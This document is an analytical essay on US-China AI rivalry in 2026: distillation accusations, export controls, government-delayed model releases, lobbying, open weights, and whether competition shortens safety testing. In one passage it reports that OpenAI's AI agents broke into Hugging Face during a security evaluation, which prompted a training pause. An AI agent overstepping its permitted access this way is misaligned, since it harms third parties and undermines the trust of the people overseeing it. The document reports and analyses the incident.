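On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. According to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026), the agencies said the distillation began in 2024 or earlier and warned American developers to protect their work.

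The officials said they were reacting to foreign companies, but they also tried to connect those companies to the Chinese state. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports their view that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. Being aware of it is much less than ordering it, though, and the commercial reasons for distillation are strong enough to explain it without an order.

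SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, but labs use far more than that in pre-training, so the amount alone doesn't support such a strong description. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

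The advisory appeared 54 days after Kimi K3, but the agencies' complaint predates the model. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their own accusations in February, and Anthropic's came 197 days before the advisory. According to TechRadar, the State Department sent a cable in the spring that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and instructed US diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. K3 may have made the agencies more willing to publish the advisory.

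China's government reacted much faster to an essay than to any model. In the essay, on Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" the next day. On Monday a foreign ministry spokesman, answering a question about it, criticised "fearmongering" and "vicious competition".

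### China's draft export controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would cover running restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and further open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

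The proposal came 38 days after the distillation advisory, but the commerce ministry had already been discussing limits for at least three months, so the advisory can't have been the original cause. The American order on Fable 5 came 126 days before the proposal and had more time to influence it. But that order stopped foreigners from using the models over the internet. The Chinese proposal would leave online access to Chinese models alone and control the underlying technology, so Chinese labs could keep earning money from foreign customers. If the ministry had only wanted to retaliate, it would probably have restricted what Americans can use.

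China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. It did not mention an American model or policy in either statement. The Manus case and the May round table are better evidence of what the ministry wanted, and they suggest that a plan to keep valuable technology in China developed over most of a year. American actions may have changed the wording or the date.

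China has used export rules to respond directly and quickly to US actions. In August 2020, two weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China restricted exports of the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok uses, which gave Beijing a say in the sale.

### How quickly governments act

Officials can criticise a foreign model or company within days. New controls on chips or technology have mostly taken months. The gaps below show only elapsed time, and some of these measures had other causes.

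| Date | Government action | Reason officials gave | Time after the possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Trump's "wake-up call" remark | R1 | 7 days after R1 |
| 9 April 2025 | US licence requirement for the H20 | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | 79 days after R1 |
| 12 June 2026 | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere | 3 days after Fable 5 |
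| June to July 2026 | Chinese talks on limiting foreign access | None in public | 1 to 3 months after Mythos |
| 8 September 2026 | US advisory on distillation | Conduct of six Chinese companies | 197 days after Anthropic's accusations |
| 14 September 2026 | Chinese foreign ministry's criticism | Amodei's essay | 2 days after the essay |
| 16 October 2026 | China's draft export controls | Preventing misuse, among other aims | 126 days after the order on Fable 5 |

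The American order of June 2026 is the exception because it was fast and binding. Lutnick could issue it in three days because the department already had a procedure for telling a company by private letter that it needs a licence. A rule for the whole industry would have had to define which models it covered. Mayer Brown suggests the department could still publish such a rule once it works out the technical thresholds.

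### Whether governments set release dates

Most of the measures above concern chips (the H20 decision), money and ownership (the order to undo the Manus purchase), or rules and access (the draft controls). The American government also decided when the public could use two of the most important models of 2026, although one might expect governments to leave release dates to the labs.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its launch and began to restore it on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June, that it was starting the release of GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at around 20 companies. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, according to Quartz (2026). Altman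 told staff that the government was approving customers one at a time. He said publicly that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers". The general release came about two weeks after the preview.

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but it had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models. It called the arrangement a short-term step and the best route to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI might have preferred a gradual launch anyway, since it was still testing the model's safeguards, so the request may have delayed the broad release by less than two weeks.

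In both cases, officials delayed an American company's product because they feared what people could do with it, not because they were reacting to a Chinese model. Chinese officials have had a similar power since August 2023, when China began requiring companies to pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public. Baidu and several competitors opened their chatbots to the public on the same day that month, once officials had approved them. From the dates alone, the companies might have looked like they were racing each other.

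The GPT-5.6 delay shows how government decisions can mislead people who look for reactions in release dates. The preview began 20 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the general release came about a week before K3. If the government had held the model back for another week, OpenAI would have launched it at almost the same time as K3, and many observers would probably have called it a reply.

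There is no well-documented case of either government making a lab release a model sooner because of a foreign one. Officials in Beijing seem to have slowed DeepSeek down when they encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips. A government can postpone a launch with a letter, but it can speed up development only gradually, by supplying chips, electricity or money, and the effect on any one release date would be very hard to see.

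### Talks on AI safety

The two governments have also discussed ways to make the contest less dangerous. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both events came before the release of DeepSeek's R1, so the talks did not begin as a reaction to Chinese labs catching up.

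During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that he thought this was possible only because the United States was ahead. If he meant it, a strong Chinese model should make Washington less willing to negotiate. He may also have wanted to reassure senators from both parties, who were urging the administration to be careful in Beijing, that it was negotiating from strength.

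Later events don't fit Bessent's condition very well. Kimi K3 narrowed the American lead in July, but officials still expected Trump and Xi to discuss AI governance at a meeting planned for 24 September, and they kept the subject on the agenda even after the distillation advisory. On the 13th Trump played down calls to slow development, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Both governments were preparing to discuss safety while trying to keep useful technology from each other.

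Mythos gave both governments reasons to cooperate on shared rules and to keep competing, because a model that finds weaknesses in software threatens banks and hospitals in either country but also gives an advantage to whichever government controls it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each side wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological "chokepoint" over it. She asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to advanced computing. Amodei proposed that combination in his essay, arguing that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation and that the United States should keep denying China the best chips.

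## Cycles that run through firms and governments at once

Amodei wants to deny China the best chips because he expects this to hold back Chinese labs. But chip controls may also have pushed those labs to work more efficiently and to publish their models' weights. If the resulting models hurt American companies and Washington responded with more controls, the cycle would run through both firms and governments.

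### From chip controls to open models and back

Such a cycle depends on five premises:

1. US export controls leave Chinese labs short of advanced chips.
2. The shortage makes the labs develop methods that need less computing power.
3. The shortage also makes them more willing to publish their weights.
4. Their cheap, open models put pressure on American labs to cut prices and publish weights too.
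5. Washington responds to that pressure with new measures, including tighter chip controls.

The chip shortage is well documented. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained that the company's problem was never money but the bans on advanced chips. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted him while defending the controls in a Johns Hopkins debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand. By 2026 money had apparently become a problem too, judging by the leaked transcript of Liang's talk to investors. Some chips also get past the controls through smuggling, which Amodei, who supports the controls, calls "rampant" in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic.

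Some of DeepSeek's efficiency work clearly resulted from the controls. The company trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 rules. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the version Nvidia sold elsewhere, so DeepSeek wrote special code to work around this. A lab with unrestricted chips would have had much less use for that code. But V3 also uses only a small part of the model for each token, which saves money on any chip, and labs outside China had used this design before. DeepSeek had reason to pursue such savings without the controls, though the controls may have made it try harder.

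### What the containment study measured

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* is the most detailed attempt to measure how Chinese developers responded to US policy. It combines Chinese policy documents, a database of open-model releases, GitHub activity, research preprints, the preprint authors' company ties, and US patents.

For the central test, the researchers counted GitHub forks (copies that developers make of public software projects) in the weeks around four American policy dates: the CHIPS Act of 9 August 2022, the chip controls of 7 October 2022 and 17 October 2023, and a further revision of the export rules on 2 December 2024. They compared each week with the one just before the event.

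A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the policy with anything else that happened in the same weeks. The researchers therefore used a triple difference, which makes two further subtractions:

(change in China − change in the US, for language-model projects) − (change in China − change in the US, for other projects)

Subtracting the American change removes the effect of events that affected both countries equally, and subtracting the gap for other projects removes any general increase in Chinese developers' activity.

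For language-model projects, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project in China and 0.012 in the United States. The gap of 0.131 is about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks. The study then subtracts the same gap for other projects and plots the result, the triple difference, week by week. If forks of other projects had risen by 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States, for example, the triple difference would be 0.091. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly limited access to chips.

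The weakest part of the study is how it assigns forks to countries. It counts every fork made between midnight and 17:59 as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, in which those 18 hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Only six hours are left for the United States. Suppose forks rose worldwide by 0.155, the sum of the two reported increases, and the rise was spread evenly over the day. This method would credit China with 0.116 and the United States with 0.039. The gap would be 0.078, or 59% of the reported one, even if the two countries had behaved identically. The comparison with other projects would remove this error only if forks of those projects had risen by as much.

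Other events around the same dates make the effect of the controls harder to isolate. The week before the controls of 7 October 2022 largely coincided with China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would probably have recovered afterwards anyway. DeepSeek released V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 revision, and that release could have led Chinese developers to copy more language-model projects even if American policy hadn't changed. The triple difference can't remove the effect of an event that affects only this kind of project and mainly one country.

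Even an accurate count of forks can't show why labs publish their weights, because it measures only what developers copy. The Chinese total includes forks of American code, such as that for Meta's Llama, and the study found that Chinese developers used American open models extensively. If the study's result holds, uncertainty about American technology increased Chinese demand for software that people can run and change themselves. Labs may have noticed that demand, but the study doesn't test this.

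The researchers also report that, after October 2022, China increased its output relative to the United States on topics such as model compression and cheaper inference. They compare the number of contributions to papers, not the share of each country's AI research devoted to these topics. If China doubled its output on every topic while US output stayed the same, the measure would rise for efficiency research even though Chinese researchers had not changed their priorities. Many Western researchers were working on the same techniques to save money.

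The paper reports associations and doesn't claim to prove that the chip controls caused the change. It also points out that both governments supported open-source AI before the controls. China's "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open and collaborative innovation in 2015, seven years earlier.

### Commercial reasons to be efficient and open

Chinese labs would have had good reasons to save computing power even without export controls. DeepSeek's low costs let it undercut domestic competitors in 2024, and OpenAI worked to reduce its serving costs in 2026 although no government was keeping chips from it. Any lab whose demand grows faster than its supply of chips has the same incentive. The controls worsened the shortage for Chinese labs, which probably affected how much efficiency work they did more than what kind.

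Openness is harder to attribute to the controls. An unknown lab can win users and a reputation by giving its model away, and Alibaba can sell cloud computing to people who run Qwen. Outside developers also improve open models for free. The containment study compared 189 official releases with 1,792 models that others had adapted from them. In every size class, the best adapted models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models.

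Timing also supports a commercial explanation. Moonshot and Zhipu moved from a mixture of open and closed models to mostly open ones. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2 in July 2025, 33 months after the main chip controls but only six months after R1 made DeepSeek famous. That looks more like Moonshot copying DeepSeek's success than responding to the controls. ByteDance faces the same American rules but sells its main Doubao models as closed products, perhaps because it already has a huge audience.

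The chip shortage gives labs one reason to publish weights, since other hosts can serve the users a lab has to turn away, as with K3. Controls therefore probably make openness more attractive to a lab already considering it, but there is little evidence that controls are why Chinese labs first adopted it.

### Whether Chinese models lead to new American controls

OpenAI's price cuts and gpt-oss are evidence of pressure on American labs, and the containment study adds a little more. Researchers at American companies often mention Chinese models in their papers, but US patents hardly mention them. The study suggests that legal caution may hide some commercial use, in which case patents understate how much competition American labs face.

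Washington did respond to K3. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*) and had also considered sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). In September the security agencies published their advisory on distillation.

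For the cycle to begin again, a measure would have to take chips away from a Chinese lab, and none of these would. The H20 licence requirement comes closest, but R1 was probably only part of the reason for it, and the US government agreed to let sales resume about three months later.

Each step also passes on only part of the effect. Suppose one control causes a shortage, the shortage changes the models, the models put pressure on American labs, and the pressure leads to a second control. If 90% of the effect survived each step, the second control would be 0.9⁴ = 66% as strong as the first, and the third would be 43% as strong as the first. The cycle would fade unless some step amplified the effect. Public alarm could do that, since one famous model may frighten officials more than its capabilities justify.

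### The China argument in Washington

Another possible cycle runs through lobbying:

1. A Chinese lab releases a strong model.
2. American firms cite China when they ask their government for lighter rules, energy or contracts.
3. The government grants something it would otherwise have refused or delayed.
4. That help lets the firms release later models sooner.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many examples of firms making such requests. In its March 2025 comments on the government's planned AI strategy, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. It argued that beating China was a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for government and relax copyright limits on training data. OpenAI sent the comments 52 days after DeepSeek released R1, and cited R1 as evidence that the American lead was small.

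In October 2025 OpenAI made a similar case for electricity. It told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, and asked for a national effort to build more. OpenAI could make this argument without pointing to a new Chinese model.

Companies cited competition with China to seek public money and oppose regulation long before Chinese labs had strong models. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. According to the AI Now Institute, the notes Mark Zuckerberg took to a 2018 congressional hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Business lobbyists also cited competition with China against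 a privacy bill in 2022, as did opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

In Richardson's terms, much of this lobbying belongs in the constant g, because firms would do it whatever Chinese labs released that year. R1 may still have made the argument more persuasive. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump revoked it on the day R1 came out, so the model can only have helped defend a decision he had already made.

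Transformer's article, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote, gives clearer evidence of what companies said than of what they gained. Counting mentions of China can also mislead, because anyone writing to an administration that cares about China has a reason to mention it. The article discloses that its publisher's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported think tanks that influenced Biden's chip policy. It acknowledges that some people who make the argument believe it.

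Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei appears to sincerely fear that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He called this his main fear in a July 2026 statement. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so banning American businesses from using Chinese open models wouldn't help. His opposition to that ban is credible because the ban would have protected Anthropic from cheap competitors. His support for chip controls is weaker evidence of sincerity because the controls also hold back those competitors.

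The concern is reasonable, because AI that finds software flaws or analyses surveillance data would be useful to any security service, and the Chinese government could demand access to a Chinese company's models. Critics mainly dispute the separate claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also doubt that China is set on racing to superintelligence, and warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so. A country can be a serious military or hacking threat without pursuing AGI, so both Amodei and his critics could be right about China, though they would still disagree about whether American labs should hurry.

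The cycle continues even when executives believe their own arguments, because persuading officials to relax a rule has the same effect on release dates either way.

### Whether the argument has brought any release forward

The best-documented policy gain came in May 2026. Officials had drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. On 21 May Trump put off signing it after talking to Sacks, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). He said the order might get in the way of the American lead over China. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks had secured a shorter window of 30 days in the order Trump signed on 2 June.

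The China argument had a receptive audience. Semafor reported that Musk and the others appealed to officials who already wanted faster AI development, including some on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) describes a White House camp that wanted light rules so American companies could compete with China. But one of Axios' sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

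This episode doesn't match the start of the proposed cycle. Fortune (2026) reported that officials were considering the order because of Mythos, an American model made by Anthropic. Trump based his argument on an existing American lead, not on a new Chinese release. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the most to gain from a shorter review, had supported the 90-day version.

A lab that used the whole window could have gained up to 60 days from the change. No lab is known to have released a model earlier because of it, and officials interrupted or delayed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the two main releases that followed the order.

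Contracts and energy don't provide an example either. Transformer reports that Scale AI, which prepares training data, won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and that the Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. Both came before R1. Large power projects take years, so any that OpenAI gained through its 2025 lobbying would mostly affect later models. If a faster permit opened a data centre early and a lab immediately trained its next model there, the model's release might move forward by, at most, the time saved. Proving this would require the original construction schedule and records of where the lab trained the model. Nobody has published such evidence for any release.

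Executives may have spent years making the China argument to Washington, but by September 2026 officials were making it on their own and using it against some of the companies. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, and that Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology and that the United States was leading by a lot. It also reports that he announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on internal and external reviews.

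### The July 2026 letter on open weights

After Kimi K3's launch, many American companies asked the government not to restrict open models, even though the launch gave them a good opportunity to call for protection from China. On 24 July, eight days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. The letter warned against "premature restrictions on open models" and asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers. It defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

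The first version of the open letter had 25 signatories, which did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by early August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic never signed. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, agreed that open models help competition but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

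Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that the letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. But it repeatedly appealed to American leadership, so the companies were still making a national argument. They used it to defend open-weight models, where Chinese labs were ahead, while the restriction under discussion was a ban on Chinese models.

Their business interests explain much of this. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit, which builds a coding service on other companies' models, welcomed Chinese models because they put pressure on prices. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which had just had to work closely with officials on GPT-5.6, feared government control over which models a company may offer. That risk may have outweighed the benefit of losing some Chinese competitors.

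The letter shows why US firms don't all make the same predictable request after a Chinese release. Anthropic thinks competition with China requires tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology widely. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a case similar to Nvidia's against rules that penalise open models, warning that other countries would take the lead in them. In China, Su's opinion piece in the state-run Global Times, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026), presented the letter as a conflict between American industry and its government. The piece leaves out Anthropic and the companies that want some controls, but it is right that the two sides wanted different things.

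### What each account predicts

If firms mainly react to each other, governments should have little effect on prices and launch dates. An account in which governments mainly react to each other is closer to Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, which describes US controls and Chinese responses snowballing into harsher measures. In a mixed cycle, a firm's action must affect a government, or a government's action must affect a firm, before the next step can happen.

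| | Firm to firm | State to state | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Days or weeks for prices and access, longer for models | Usually months after the other government's measure | Fast product changes, slower policy, then effects on later models |
| What changes | Products with a close foreign substitute | Chips, licences and access, whether or not products compete | Competing products first, then whatever the new rules affect |
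| Reasons people give | Managers cite customers and rivals | Officials cite the other government | Firms cite China to officials, and officials cite foreign firms |
| If one government left the contest | Prices and releases continue much as before | The other government gradually relaxes its measures | Firms still compete, but with different chips, rules and reasons to publish weights |

The next table compares the main cases with these predictions. "Yes" means an account explains most of the evidence, and "partly" means it explains some of it. Times are measured from the possible trigger and don't prove that it was the cause.

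| Case | Time | Firm to firm | State to state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shows more reasoning after R1 | 17 days | yes | no | no |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss after R1 | 197 days | yes | no | partly |
| US restricts the H20 after R1 | 79 days | no | partly | partly |
| US lets H20 sales resume after China's rare-earth limits | about 3 months | no | yes | no |
| Trump shortens the model-review window | no clear trigger | no | partly | partly |
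| OpenAI cuts Luna's price after K3 | 14 days | partly | no | no |
| US firms defend open weights after K3 | 8 days | no | no | yes |
| US agencies issue the distillation advisory after Anthropic's accusations | 197 days | no | no | yes |
| China drafts export controls after the Fable 5 order | 126 days | no | partly | no |

Rivalry between firms best explains product changes, and rivalry between states best explains events involving chips. Two cases clearly require both explanations. K3 led officials to discuss restrictions, which led American companies to write their letter. Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese labs of distillation, and security agencies later took up the complaint. These sequences ended in a letter and a warning, and neither is known to have changed the release date of a later model. There is therefore evidence for several links in a cycle involving both firms and governments,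 but no documented case of a complete cycle.

No government has left the contest, so the last prediction is untested. Washington's decision to let H20 sales resume in July 2025 was a small step in that direction. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and DeepSeek published those of V4 Pro the following April, as the firm-to-firm account predicts. But the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip, and Chinese labs were still short of computing power. Unrestricted sales of the best chips would be a better test. If Moonshot and DeepSeek then began to keep their strongest models closed because they could serve all their customers themselves, export controls would look like a major cause of Chinese openness.

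## Whether reacting to a rival shortens safety work

A lab that brings a launch forward by a week may shorten safety testing, which is among the last jobs before release. Competition could also lead a lab to weaken its safety commitments, or to put more computing power into capability research, which could make models improve faster than people learn to control them. A price cut does none of this directly, but it increases use. If a model's safeguards miss one dangerous request in a million, five times the traffic brings five times as many misses.

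### Testing time at OpenAI

The most direct evidence of shorter testing is a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

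OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The claim is plausible for tests with fixed questions, which computers can run in parallel. It is less convincing for the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described, because people may need weeks with a model before they think of the right thing to try.

Four days after the article, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets its rules for handling the most dangerous capabilities. Every major model goes through automated tests before release. Slower work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, follows if an internal safety group asks for it. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) linked OpenAI's greater use of automated tests to faster product development. OpenAI could therefore make its testing much shorter without breaking its own rules.

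The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, but the rivals it named were Meta, Google and xAI, all American. Altman's stated reasons for releasing o3 that month didn't concern DeepSeek either. R1 may have added to the general hurry at OpenAI, but there is no evidence in this episode that it led to the shorter tests.

Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after Kimi K3, before its programme of paying outsiders to attack the model was ready. This is the closest case to a test slipping after a particular Chinese release, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic gave no sign that K3 was the reason.

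A lab can launch a model early without cutting any testing. Suppose it finishes its tests on day 60 and plans to launch on day 75. If a rival's model appears on day 62, the lab can launch at once without skipping tests, but if the rival's model appears on day 50, launching at once means skipping ten days of them. A lab with a finished model in reserve would always be in the safer position. OpenAI was somewhere in between with o3-mini, which it had finished but was still preparing for release when R1 appeared.

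### Framework clauses about rivals' conduct

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. For "Critical" capability, it also requires them during development. A section on "marginal risk" allows an exception if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

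The clause applies to any frontier developer, so a release by Moonshot or DeepSeek could trigger it. Open weights would make the last condition easy to meet. People who download a model can remove its refusals and run it without monitoring, so almost any safeguard on a closed service would be stronger. The condition about overall risk would then be the main constraint, but it also becomes easier to meet once a dangerous capability is freely available.

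OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell when it is used. In August 2026, when OpenAI explained its handling of Astra, its most capable model, it announced no such use. But a competitor's careless release could also influence OpenAI's safety decisions without any public notice, because under the framework the internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. These rules may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was planning a new version.

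Anthropic went further and dropped its original approach on 24 February 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic explained that the old policy had required it to reduce its own models' risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy separates the protections Anthropic thinks each level of capability calls for from those it plans to adopt itself.

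Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The weakness of this argument is that every lab can make it about its rivals. If they all do, none will pause, even if each would have paused had the others done so.

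This is the clearest case of a lab weakening a commitment because of competition, but Anthropic didn't single out Chinese labs. Several of them had released models around the Lunar New Year, one to two weeks earlier, but that was probably too recent to have prompted a rewrite of this size. OpenAI and Google were also closer competitors.

### Labs that slowed down or gave up capability

OpenAI slowed its research in the weeks after K3, when competitive pressure should have been strong. In July 2026 its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security evaluation. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 33 days after K3's launch, says that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that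 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The new precautions also required computing power on an ongoing basis. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If OpenAI monitored an entire training run and had no spare chips, a 60-day run would take 72 days, giving a competitor that skipped the monitoring a 12-day advantage.

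Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI's policy called for a pause at the Critical level, and after the break-in it had its reputation to protect. Even so, OpenAI kept its commitment when breaking it would have been commercially useful. It cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol three days after the announcement, so it could compete hard on price while holding back its research.

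Competitors' progress can be a reason for more safety work. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company felt urgency partly because it had to prepare for similar capabilities appearing elsewhere.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it was about to publish, to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier K3 had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still much better at hacking.

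Removing data suits an open-weight model because the effect stays with the model after release, when Moonshot can't monitor people who run it on their own machines, though those people may be able to train some of the missing skill back in. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments. Whatever its motive, it accepted a lower score in a market where labs compete on scores. Zhipu similarly delayed GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for security checks.

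### A race for a prize with shared risk

Economists have studied how competition speeds up capability research itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides once how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

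Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. In Gan's calibration, an extra year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. Waiting also has a cost, since each month with a dangerous model adds some risk. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the whole period) by at least

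Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The discount rate is multiplied by three because each lab bears only a third of the danger it creates. Under a rule that binds every lab, the threshold is r, or 0.25%, because no lab falls behind by waiting and the labs count all of the danger.

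| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

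If x is the percentage of computing power that goes to capability research, the takeoff period in months is

T = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83√(50/x)).

Cutting research's share of computing power from 50% to 25% adds only about four months. Reaching 69 months requires stopping research almost entirely, because Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually amounts to a lot.

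Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50% on research. The calculation therefore shows how far labs would slow down under a common rule if they raced this hard and the risk were that high, but not whether real labs do race this hard. With a 25% risk at full speed, the common rule would still cut research to 0.72%, which gives a takeoff period of about 48 months. Below a risk of about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose 50%. If labs learned nothing from safety research, they wouldn't slow down at all, whether racing or under the common rule.

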